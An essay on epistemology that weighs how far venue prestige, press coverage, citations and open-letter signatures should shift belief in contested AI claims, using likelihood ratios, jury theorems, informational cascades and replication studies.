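# How much venue prestige and media attention should count as evidence for contested AI claims

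## Endorsement signals and the claims they accompany

An endorsement signal is a sign that other people back a claim, or have at least noticed it. Familiar signals include publication in a journal or at a conference, a book publisher's name, press coverage, citations by other researchers, and signatures on an open letter. People rely on these signals when they can't assess the evidence themselves, which is usually the case with claims about artificial intelligence. For example, a reader may learn that a paper in *Nature* reports a new ability in a language model, or that several hundred professors have signed a call for regulation, and then learn that other well-informed people disagree. The reader has no access to the model and can't follow the statistics, but still has to decide how much to believe.

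How much an endorsement should change readers' confidence in a claim depends on what the endorsers looked at and how often they endorse claims that turn out to be false. Researchers have studied this mostly in psychology, economics and medicine, and much less in AI.

### What the gatekeepers examine

In-house editors at *Nature* read each submission first and reject papers whose claims lack robust support. The rest typically go to two or three outside reviewers, often for several rounds. Skipper (2021), the journal's editor in chief, writes in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that a paper must also have outstanding scientific importance and reach a conclusion of interest to readers across disciplines. These two criteria have little to do with whether the conclusion is true. A sound but dull paper will end up elsewhere, so its absence from *Nature* is weak evidence against it.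 Favoring surprising results may even reduce accuracy, since such results are less likely to be true to begin with.

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where review is quicker than at journals. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, asks reviewers to score a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only a reviewer who picks 5 affirms having checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and one who picks 3, or "fairly confident", declares that they did not. Authors submit code and data in a separate supplementary file, which reviewers don't have to read. For theory papers, the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines ask reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line of a proof. The conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can see what the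 reviewers examined.

After review had finished, the organisers of ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, ran final consistency checks and found over 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. Reviewers had caught many other made-up references earlier, and the organisers had rejected those submissions. A fake reference suggests that nobody had traced that part of the argument back to its source, though it doesn't make the paper's main result false.

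Book publishers check less than many readers assume. They treat fact-checking as the author's job, according to Columbia Journalism Review, though editors do work on the text, sometimes heavily. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes on a book about AI and truth. The book was still published with 26 faulty quotations, including some whose wording an AI tool had altered.

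The press did better in that case. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quotation, and two days later the story was on the front page. But the reporter was checking whether someone had said the quoted words, which reporters are well placed to find out. It is harder to establish whether a technical claim is correct, and a reporter on deadline will usually have to ask other experts. Whether a story runs at all depends largely on its news value. There is little systematic evidence on how journalists check technical claims.

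Citations have no gatekeeper. Each author decides alone what to cite, for reasons that include giving background and criticising the cited work. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents reported that 54% of the references had a minor or very minor influence on their research choices. Still, the estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for a work with 10,000. But an influential work can be inaccurate, and a work's existing citations partly affect how many more it gets. Respondents picked at random to see how often a work had been cited rated the overall quality of less-cited works lower than respondents who didn't see the count.

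An open letter is the least selective endorsement signal. Its organisers may verify signatories' identities, but otherwise signatories only have to agree with the text and need not have studied the evidence for it.

### Four kinds of claim

A signal can be informative about one kind of claim and nearly worthless for another, and writing about AI tends to mix the kinds together. For example, researchers might report in one paper that a language model scored 85% on a medical licensing exam, and that doctors who consulted the model in a trial made fewer diagnostic errors. In the same paper, they might predict that hospitals will employ fewer doctors within ten years and urge medical schools to cut their intake.

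Anyone with access to the model and the questions can check the exam score. A trained reader can likewise check a mathematical proof, and so can a computer if the proof is in a formal language. Prestige matters for such results only until someone checks them.

Simple arithmetic in a successful book can go unchecked for a while. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) explained in a correction that the population figure came from a government document that gave litres where it should have given cubic metres. WIRED (2025) quoted the original line when it covered the error. With the right units, the data centre could use about 5.3 billion litres a year, compared with about 5.1 billion for the town's residents, a ratio of roughly 1.05.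 A reader named Andy Masley had questioned the figure. It can be checked with one division. Spread over some 88,000 residents, the uncorrected figure comes to about 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water.

The diagnostic trial in the imagined paper produced an empirical finding, and testing it properly requires another trial. Peer review is best suited to this kind of claim. Reviewers can judge whether the trial's design supports the conclusion, though they mostly have to take the reported data on trust.

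Reviewers cannot check the prediction about hospital jobs at the time of publication. They can object to bad reasoning, but beyond that their approval is only as reliable as their forecasting, and being good at running medical trials doesn't guarantee being good at forecasting.

The advice to medical schools is a recommendation that combines forecasts with judgements about which downsides are worth accepting, so someone could accept every fact in the paper and still reject the advice. A recommendation may also leave its forecast unstated. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gives no probability. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

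So when the imagined paper appears in a famous journal, the journal's reputation is some evidence for the trial, a little for the exam score, and hardly any for the prediction about jobs, which the headlines will probably be about.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

Probability theory uses a prior and a likelihood ratio to work out how much a signal should change a reader's belief in a claim, and this is the standard method. The prior is the probability the reader gives the claim before considering the signal. The likelihood ratio is how often the signal accompanies true claims divided by how often it accompanies false ones. If the ratio is 1, the reader learns nothing from the signal.

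Suppose the prior is 20%, and suppose the signal accompanies 30% of true claims and 15% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2. These figures are invented, but it helps to picture 1,000 claims of this sort:

| | True claims | False claims | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 60 | 120 | 180 | 33% |
| Without the signal | 140 | 680 | 820 | 17% |
| All claims | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

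A reader who sees the signal should go from 20% to 33%. The same sum is quicker in odds, where the rule is

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, or 33%. A missing signal instead multiplies the original odds by 70% divided by 85%, or about 0.82, which lowers the probability only to 17%. The drop is small because most true claims never get a signal such as publication in a top journal.

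The endorsed claim is still more likely false than true. The signal is twice as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, but false claims outnumbered true ones four to one at the start. Raising this reader's confidence from 20% to 90% would require a signal with a likelihood ratio of 36. The starting probability matters just as much. With the same ratio of 2, a claim at 50% rises to 67%, and a far-fetched one at 2% rises to about 4%.

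A second signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the reader's confidence from 33% to 50%, but only if the second endorser had reached their own judgement. A newspaper that covers a paper because *Nature* published it is relying on *Nature*'s judgement, so its coverage adds much less.

The hard part is determining the inputs. Readers have to choose their own priors, and people on opposite sides of a contested claim will start from different ones. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio, because it depends on how the gatekeepers behave and not on anyone's opinion of the claim. Researchers can therefore try to measure it.

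### Replication as a stand-in for truth

To measure a signal's likelihood ratio, researchers first have to sort claims into true and false without using the signal. There is no definitive list of which empirical findings are true, so as a proxy they usually use whether a finding held up when someone tested it again.

"Tested again" can mean reproduced or replicated. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines both terms in a way that many researchers now follow. Reproduction means repeating the same analysis on the same data, ideally with the original code, to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replication means collecting or finding new data to answer the same question. A failed reproduction points to a mistake or a gap in the record, but a failed replication could mean many things, including that the original result was a fluke.

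SCORE, a large programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried both on social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the reproductions in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it from the authors for only 24.3% of them. Of the 145 papers they assessed, 52.6% reproduced precisely and 72.1% at least approximately. The rate of precise reproduction was 75% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 11% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

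In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers using new data. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper counts once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

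"About half" is the share of those findings that replicated, which can differ from the share that are true. The figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A replication can also miss a real effect through bad luck, or because the new setting differs in some way that nobody realised was important. And it can succeed when the original conclusion is wrong, for example if both studies used the same faulty questionnaire or overlooked the same confounding factor. Reproduction can also repeat an error, since, as the National Academies point out, an undetected bug in the code will give the same wrong answer every time. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, reports in its overview of SCORE that a claim's success on one kind of test was only modestly correlated with its success on another.

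The success rate of "about half" is not a likelihood ratio either, because SCORE drew its papers from well-known journals. Tyner and colleagues note that papers from less prominent journals might have done better or worse. Judging how much an endorsement counts as evidence requires a comparable success rate for claims that lacked it.

An imperfect measure of truth also tends to make signals look weaker than they are. Take the 1,000 claims from the table and suppose that 80% of the true ones replicate and 10% of the false ones do. If these rates are the same with and without the signal, the signal accompanies 25% of the claims that replicate and about 16% of those that don't. A researcher who treats replication as truth will then report a ratio of about 1.6 when the real one is 2. The signal can instead look stronger than it is if prestigious papers share flaws that their replications repeat,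 because some false claims that carry the signal are then counted as true.

Both tests need some care when applied to AI. If a benchmark's questions leaked into a model's training data, anyone who reran the benchmark would get the same high score, and the score would still overstate what the model can do. When a company withdraws a model or keeps it private, outsiders may not be able to rerun anything. A forecast can't be replicated, so the reader has to wait for its date to arrive.

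## What theory says about trusting endorsements

Readers usually have to form a view on a contested AI claim before anyone has tried to replicate it, with little to go on except endorsements. Philosophers and economists have used mostly theoretical models to work out when it is reasonable to rely on other people's judgement. These models can't supply the likelihood ratio for publication in *Nature*, which has to be estimated from data. But they identify which facts about the endorsers matter, and most of the models make predictions that data could refute.

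### Five tests for a layperson

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He lists five things to look at: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how third parties rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

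Experts' arguments are of limited help to laypeople, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true or whether they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks laypeople can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Fluency is weaker evidence because people can rehearse it.

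Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader therefore learns little when a company-sponsored report avoids an unfavourable conclusion, and would learn much more if it reached one.

Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence of all. Laypeople can check them without being experts, he argues, because questions that only experts can answer today often become easy later. Hardly anyone can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something, even if the layperson has no idea how they do it. The layperson can then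 also trust people whom that expert has trained or vouches for.

Endorsements fall under agreement and third-party ratings. On Goldman's account, the value of both ultimately depends on track records. A journal's approval is worth something if its reviewers, or the people who trained them, have a history of being right about things that others could check. That history exists for some AI claims, but mostly not yet for predictions about the next twenty years. If Goldman is right, past accuracy should predict future accuracy better than titles and prizes do. Researchers can test this wherever experts have made enough checkable predictions.

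Applying the tests also takes some expertise. A complete outsider may not know which prizes are serious, or whether a rebuttal answered the objection. Goldman calls his conclusions mixed.

### The case for counting heads

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member is right 60% of the time. A majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters this rises to 75%, and with 101 to about 98%. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%.

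The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time, or that voters in a large group are right more than half the time on average. It also assumes that they vote for what they believe and that their errors are independent, meaning that, given the right answer, one person's mistake doesn't change the chance that another person is mistaken.

If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. Adding experts therefore makes the majority less reliable on questions that systematically mislead them. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that we can't safely assume experts are competent, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly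 more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. If experts did perform at chance, the number who endorsed a claim would be no evidence for it.

An open letter also lists only the people who said yes, so it can't be read as a vote. In Condorcet's model, if each judge is right 60% of the time, every yes multiplies the odds on the claim by 60/40, or 1.5, and every no divides them by the same amount. A vote of 55 to 45 therefore raises the odds about 58-fold, the same as a vote of 10 to 0. A reader who sees 55 signatures but not the number of refusals can't work out how much the odds should change.

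Taken literally, the model also gives absurd results. If 350 independent judges of this quality signed a letter and nobody refused, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 10<sup>61</sup>. A real letter would be far weaker evidence, even if everyone invited signed it, because people who work in the same field tend to make the same mistakes.

### How far to defer

Another case for deference starts from modesty about one's own reasoning. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people with limited abilities who work together, as jurors do, may reasonably decline to rank their own standards of reasoning among the best available. Gregory Lewis goes much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which started a long argument among people interested in effective altruism. Lewis thinks a person's confidence in a claim should nearly always follow the balance of opinion among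 people at least as well placed to judge it, with the person's own opinion counted as one among these.

The argument starts with two people who are equally good at identifying trees. They have discussed a particular tree at length and share all the same information, but one is 80% confident that it is an oak and the other is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, since there is no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that the two should also say 60%, because each knows the other is just as reliable, and holding an opinion doesn't make it more likely to be right. If the other person is an expert, their opinion should get more than equal weight, just as someone with a sundial and an atomic clock should rely on the clock rather than average the two.

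People often reply that they have found a decisive argument. Lewis's example is a student who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then discovers that economists disagree about minimum wages. Those economists have all taken the introductory course, so it is much more likely that they know something the student doesn't than that they all overlooked the argument. A critic who shows that the experts are biased also has to explain why he or she is less biased or otherwise better placed to judge.

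Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, thinks this kind of symmetry argument ignores information. People who are dreaming usually believe they are awake. If people spend a third of their lives asleep, someone who considered only their feeling of being awake might conclude that there is a substantial chance they are dreaming. But a person who is awake has much more evidence than that feeling, and should use it. Similarly, someone who has practised good methods of reasoning, or who has read the paper when others haven't, shouldn't disregard that fact just because a crank would say something similar.

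Lewis can accept this in principle and still ask for results. In his judgement, the best-regarded contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not. This is an impression, but one could test it by collecting cases where careful outsiders rejected an expert consensus, without picking them in hindsight, and counting how often the outsiders were right.

The harder problem for modesty is deciding whose opinions to count. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was not coming, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. Predictions about AI and employment have the same problem, since machine learning researchers know the systems and economists know labour markets. Lewis admits that choosing the right group can lead the reader back into the details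 that deference was supposed to avoid.

### When the evidence replaces the endorsement

Even someone who likes deference has to say what happens when they get to see the evidence. Yudkowsky's answer is that argument screens off authority. If a claim is true, there will tend to be evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence will tend to endorse the claim. The endorsement is connected to the truth only through the evidence. So a reader who has all the evidence learns nothing further from the endorsement:

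P(claim | evidence, endorsement) = P(claim | evidence).

He illustrates the idea with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night then adds nothing, because the time of day was useful only as a clue about whether the sprinkler was on.

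A computer-checked proof comes about as close to this ideal as anything does, but most evidence falls well short. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence the argument leaves out, and that judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. Lewis makes the same point with the economics student, who has a good argument but not all the evidence. The two sides disagree less about the equation than about how often a reader can use it. Someone who has read only the abstract of an AI paper clearly can't use it yet, but someone who has run the model may be able to.

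This gives a prediction that can be tested on findings that other researchers have since tried to replicate. If sample size, strength of statistical evidence and study design capture the evidence well, journal rank should not help predict which findings replicate once a model includes those details. If rank still helps, editors and reviewers are picking up something the details miss. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because rank might not have predicted replication even without the other details in the model.

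### When to distrust a consensus

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky tries to predict where experts and institutions will go wrong. He starts from the stock market, where anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. So an amateur who thinks they have found an obvious error in the price of Google shares is almost certainly mistaken. Most institutions have no such mechanism. The people in charge may gain nothing from getting things right, or the people who know better may have no way to prove it to them.

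*Book Review* (Scott Alexander, 2017) describes a toy model of science from the book it reviews. In the model, researchers take up any project that promises two citations per day of work, and funders want their names in papers next to famous scientists. A project that would do a great deal of good but bring neither citations nor prestige won't happen. If the funders cared about doing good, one public-spirited researcher could fix this. Since both groups have other goals, the project needs a researcher and a funder who are each willing to set those goals aside and who find each other. The same reasoning applies to endorsements. If reviewers lose nothing by approving a false claim and journalists gain readers from an exciting one, there is no particular reason to expect their approval to be accurate.

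The book's leading example is monetary policy in Japan. Yudkowsky had concluded from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. The bank's governors had little to gain personally from changing the policy. When the bank did change it in 2013, he wrote that the economy promptly improved. But official figures show that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the global financial crisis, and it is hard to see any change in the trend afterwards. The bank also failed for years to get the sustained inflation it was aiming for. An economist whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on still thinks the new policy helped, but considers "trillions" excessive. Yudkowsky may well have chosen the right side in the debate, but he misread the evidence that was supposed to vindicate him. This doesn't refute the theory about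 incentives, but it weakens the example meant to show that a careful layperson can judge such disputes.

Alexander has a different complaint, that the book judges modesty by the wrong standard. He thinks modesty is mainly useful for avoiding mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky says he would take modest people more seriously if their modesty led them to great achievements. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. He couldn't find the flaw in the pitch, but he was better off reflecting that people who bought time-shares came to regret it. Alexander also finds the book vague about when to trust one's own judgement. Yudkowsky himself warns the sloppy reader, in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

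The useful part of the theory is its testable prediction that endorsements track the truth better when endorsers are penalized for mistakes, for example by losing a bet, than when they aren't. If anonymous reviewers with nothing at stake were as accurate as people betting their own money on the same claims, incentives would matter less than Yudkowsky thinks.

### Many names, few judges

The jury theorem's independence condition deserves a closer look, because it is the one that endorsement signals break most often. Goldman shows with a short calculation what goes wrong. When two people endorse a claim, the likelihood ratio of the pair is the likelihood ratio of the first endorsement multiplied by

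P(second endorses | first endorsed, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorsed, claim false).

A blind follower endorses whatever the guru endorses, whether it is true or false, so the follower's endorsement adds no evidence. A second endorser can be selective and still add nothing. Suppose a newspaper covers 80% of the true AI claims in a certain journal and 80% of the false ones. Its choices are unrelated to truth, so its coverage leaves the odds that a claim is true unchanged. If its reporters phoned outside experts and dropped enough weak papers to bring coverage of the false claims down to 60%, coverage would multiply those odds by 1.33. The reader therefore needs to know whether the second endorser could have caught an error that the first one missed. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, for the same reason. He thinks creationists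 depend more heavily on the opinions of a few leaders.

Most real endorsers are somewhere between a blind follower and an independent judge. A standard formula from statistics puts a number on this. Suppose *n* judges each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of endorsers:

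*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Actual judges | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 350 | 19.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Even at a correlation as low as 0.2, 350 signatories provide only as much information as about 5 independent judges, or about 19 if the correlation is 0.05. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so another 9,650 signatures from the same kind of people would add almost no information. Agreement from a few people in a rival school of thought would add more. As a very rough illustration, replacing the 350 judges in the earlier calculation with 5 reduces the absurd factor of more than 10<sup>61</sup> to about 7.6, which would raise a reader's confidence from 20% to about 65%.

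That last figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the formula assumes that every judge is equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the reader takes a simple average of numerical estimates. But signatories come in clusters, such as colleagues at one company, and a signature records agreement, not a numerical estimate. The formula also leaves out any bias that pushes the whole group the same way on every question, and collecting more signatures wouldn't reveal it.

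The biggest difficulty is that people rarely measure ρ, which requires the same judges to answer many questions whose answers later become known. No such record exists for a one-off statement about the long-term risks of AI, so ρ is a guess, and guessing 0.05 instead of 0.2 makes the letter seem about four times as informative. Forecasting tournaments can come closer to measuring it. If experts' errors are correlated, averaging more forecasts should improve accuracy quickly at first and then hardly at all, and the point where it levels off gives an estimate of ρ. If accuracy were still improving steadily at the thousandth forecaster, the worry about correlated judges would be overblown.

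### How endorsements stop carrying information

Deference can make independent opinions correlated. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulated crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another, each averaging their own impression with the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the right weight. If everyone gives 80% of the weight to the crowd, the average of 100 guesses is about as precise as that of 5 independent ones. Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two estimates, one based on their own evidence and one that also takes account of everybody else's views. They should announce the first and act on the second, but open letters and citation counts don't give them a way to do that.

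Endorsements are weaker evidence when people can see only what others decided, not how confident they were. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did before them does best to copy the previous person, whatever their own information suggests. A cascade can therefore form even when nobody is lazy or irrational.

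In a hypothetical example, researchers decide one at a time whether to sign a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and can see who has already signed but not why.

1. Anna goes first. She has nothing but her own evidence, which is favourable, so she signs.
2. Ben can infer that Anna's evidence was favourable. If his is too, he signs. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Either way, suppose that he signs.
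3. Chloe's evidence is unfavourable. Anna's signature multiplies the odds by 1.5, and Chloe's own evidence divides them by 1.5. That leaves Ben's signature, which is worth a factor of only 1.14 because he may have tossed a coin. But 1.14 is still more than 1, so Chloe signs against her own evidence.
4. David knows that Chloe would have signed whatever her evidence was. Her signature tells him nothing, so he is in exactly the position she was in, and he signs too. So does everybody after him.

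The two informative signatures raise the probability that the statement is true from 50% to 63%, and it stays there even when the list reaches a thousand names. If ten researchers had each decided on their own evidence and all signed, the probability would have been 98%. Cascades of refusal can start in the same way, and with these numbers a little over a third of all cascades settle on the wrong answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that a cascade can block learning completely.

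A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a test of the statement that counts against it by a factor of 2. The probability drops to about 46%, and the next researcher goes back to relying on her own evidence, however many names are already on the list. A quick change in a field's mood therefore deserves attention, because it may mean that the earlier agreement never contained much information rather than that the new evidence is especially strong.

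The model fits some signals better than others. Peer reviewers usually write their first reports without seeing each other's, so they can't easily start a cascade, whereas citations, press stories and signatures accumulate publicly, one after another. Scientists also publish their reasons, which the model rules out, and a signatory who reads the evidence interrupts the cascade. Researchers can test for a cascade by giving randomly chosen items an early endorsement and tracking whether the advantage lasts. It should fade if later endorsers judge for themselves, but persist in a cascade, even for items of poor quality.

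### Surprising claims in careful venues

Endorsements can mislead readers when endorsers don't judge independently. A venue's endorsement can also mislead them because of what its editors like to publish, even when its reviewers are careful and work independently.

Suppose two equally careful journals each accept 60% of the true claims they consider and 20% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. The first considers 1,000 claims that each have a 50% chance of being true. It publishes 300 true claims and 100 false ones, so 75% of its papers are right. The second also considers 1,000 claims, but it prefers surprising ones, which have only a 10% chance of being true. It publishes 60 true claims and 180 false ones, so only 25% of its papers are right, even though its reviewers are just as careful. To match the first journal's 75%, they would need a likelihood ratio of 27.

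Acceptance by the second journal is still evidence for a claim, since it raises the probability from 10% to 25%. A reader who already considers a claim far-fetched shouldn't lower its probability again because the journal favors far-fetched claims. Readers go wrong when they see the journal's name and forget that the claim started at 10%. Headlines about AI encourage this mistake because the most surprising results get the most coverage.

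If excitement also makes the editors more lenient, the endorsement itself is weaker evidence, and the reader should discount it. If the second journal accepted 40% of false claims instead of 20%, its likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and a claim with a prior of 10% would reach only 14%.

Researchers could use replication data to tell these two cases apart if they had a measure of how plausible each finding seemed beforehand, ideally from people who hadn't seen the results. If prestigious journals are careful but favor surprising findings, their papers might replicate no better than other journals' papers overall, but they should replicate better when the findings compared seemed equally plausible. If they don't, prestigious journals aren't more careful than the others.

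## Are findings in top journals more accurate?

Economics is a good field for testing whether top journals publish more accurate findings, because many teams often estimate the same number and publish in journals of very different rank. For instance, many papers estimate how a higher minimum wage affects teenage employment. If top journals select more accurate work, their estimates should usually be closer to the truth than other journals' estimates of the same number.

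In *Do Better Journals Publish Better Estimates?*, Slichter and Tran (2025) compared 14,387 estimates from 871 papers published since 1990. The papers belong to 24 literatures, each of which estimates a single number, such as the effect of price on beer drinking or the social cost of carbon. Slichter and Tran took most of the estimates from existing meta-analyses and ranked the journals by a citation-based measure. They then asked how far off readers would be if they picked a random estimate at the rank of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the top journal in the data, or at the rank of *Industrial and Labor Relations Review*, a respected journal that comes 92nd.

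### Measuring accuracy without knowing the truth

Nobody knows the true effect of the minimum wage, so nobody can measure these errors directly. But if the estimates at two journal ranks have the same average and the same spread, they are equally accurate, whatever the true effect is. Similarly, if two archers shoot at a target hidden behind a sheet and leave the same pattern of holes in it, they are equally accurate, wherever the bullseye is.

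Slichter and Tran measured accuracy by the mean squared error, which has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their average. For each literature, Slichter and Tran fitted a line relating the average estimate to journal rank, allowing for the year of the data. The slopes centred on roughly zero, and much of the variation between them may have been noise. Where the averages differed, Slichter and Tran assumed that the top journals' average was correct and counted the whole gap as bias in the lower-ranked journals. Assuming instead that the truth lay halfway between the two averages made little difference.

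The treatment of extreme estimates mattered more. An error ratio above 1 in this table means that the top journals were more accurate:

| Extreme estimates | Error ratio (95% interval) | Chance that the top-journal estimate is closer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1.10 (0.49 to 2.48) | 51% (40% to 62%) |
| Dropped | 0.77 (0.56 to 1.05) | 47% (43% to 51%) |
| Kept, with all estimates converted to percentiles | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.47) | 53% (50% to 56%) |

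The middle result of the three is a ratio of 1.1, with a 51% chance that the top journal's estimate is closer to the true value. If the true value were 3, a ratio of 1.1 would be the difference between estimating 3.20 and 3.21. The first interval is wide enough to allow a large advantage for either rank, so the evidence for "no meaningful difference" comes from the other two rows and from how rarely the answer changed when Slichter and Tran varied the analysis. In nearly all of their 288 versions, the top journal's estimate had a 45% to 55% chance of being closer.

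One check, which used only the first estimate in each paper, favoured the top journals in one of its three versions. The percentile version gave a ratio of 1.50 (interval 1.21 to 1.87), but the other two gave 0.67 and 0.75, which favour the lower-ranked journals.

### What the 51% compares

The 51% figure compares two tiers of reputable journals, so it doesn't mean that publication in a top journal is worthless as evidence. It isn't a likelihood ratio, and because the sample contains only published papers, it can't show whether published work is more accurate than unpublished work.

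An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose researchers write up 100 true claims and 100 false ones, which end up as follows:

| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top journals | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Middling journals | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Unpublished | 70 | 85 | 45% |

Top journals publish 10% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, so publication there has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. Publication in a middling journal has the same likelihood ratio, so a reader who already knows that a claim was published should not become more or less confident on learning which of the two tiers published it. Slichter and Tran's data cover only the first two rows of the table.

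The sample also consists of questions that economists have studied for years, often decades, whereas a contested claim about AI is more likely to be new and to rest on one or two papers. The result concerns only how close the estimates are to the truth, so a paper in a top journal may still be more valuable because it introduces a better method or addresses a more important question.

### Why top journals don't pull ahead

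Referees and editors surely prefer accurate papers, other things being equal, so the result needs explaining. Slichter and Tran consider six explanations and report evidence against four.

One possible explanation is that top journals publish earlier in a debate, when standards are lower. They do seem to publish somewhat earlier, but Slichter and Tran's results changed little when they accounted for publication order. Another is that lower-ranked journals match the top ones by copying their methods and data. If so, later estimates should move towards those in top-journal papers, mostly in lower-ranked journals. Slichter and Tran found little sign of such movement and no sign that it occurred mostly in lower-ranked journals. They consider their evidence against these two explanations the strongest.

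Their evidence against the next two explanations is more speculative. Top journals might study unusual populations, so their papers could be right about their own settings but far from the general value. This would have to cancel out the top journals' other advantages almost exactly, and their standard errors, which should be visibly smaller, are only slightly smaller at best. Top journals might also prefer unbiased but noisy studies, because noise averages out over a whole literature. If so, the average of ten top-journal estimates should be clearly more accurate than the average of ten others. In most versions of the analysis it wasn't, though it was in some that assumed the top journals were unbiased.

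A fifth possibility is that careful reviewing and a preference for surprising results cancel out. Slichter and Tran couldn't test this properly because there is no good measure of how surprising each estimate was. As an indirect test, they checked whether high estimates tended to appear in better journals after an unusually low estimate, when a high one should be more surprising. They found no such pattern.

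The remaining explanation is that reviewers can't see most of what makes an estimate wrong. Economists given the same data and research design still produce widely varying estimates, and a follow-up study found that data cleaning accounted for more of the variation than research design did. Referees rarely have grounds to reject a paper over one defensible data-cleaning choice, and they can't see coding errors in the text. This seems to me the simplest explanation. It may mean that standards are high even at lower-ranked journals, or that nobody can tell a good estimate from a slightly worse one.

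### Replication rates in well-known journals

Two equally accurate tiers of journals could both be good or both be poor. The SCORE programme gives a rough idea of how accurate they are. About half of the papers it tested from 54 well-known journals replicated, with effects typically less than half their original size. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that about 40% of the papers showed no significant effect the second time, and about 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

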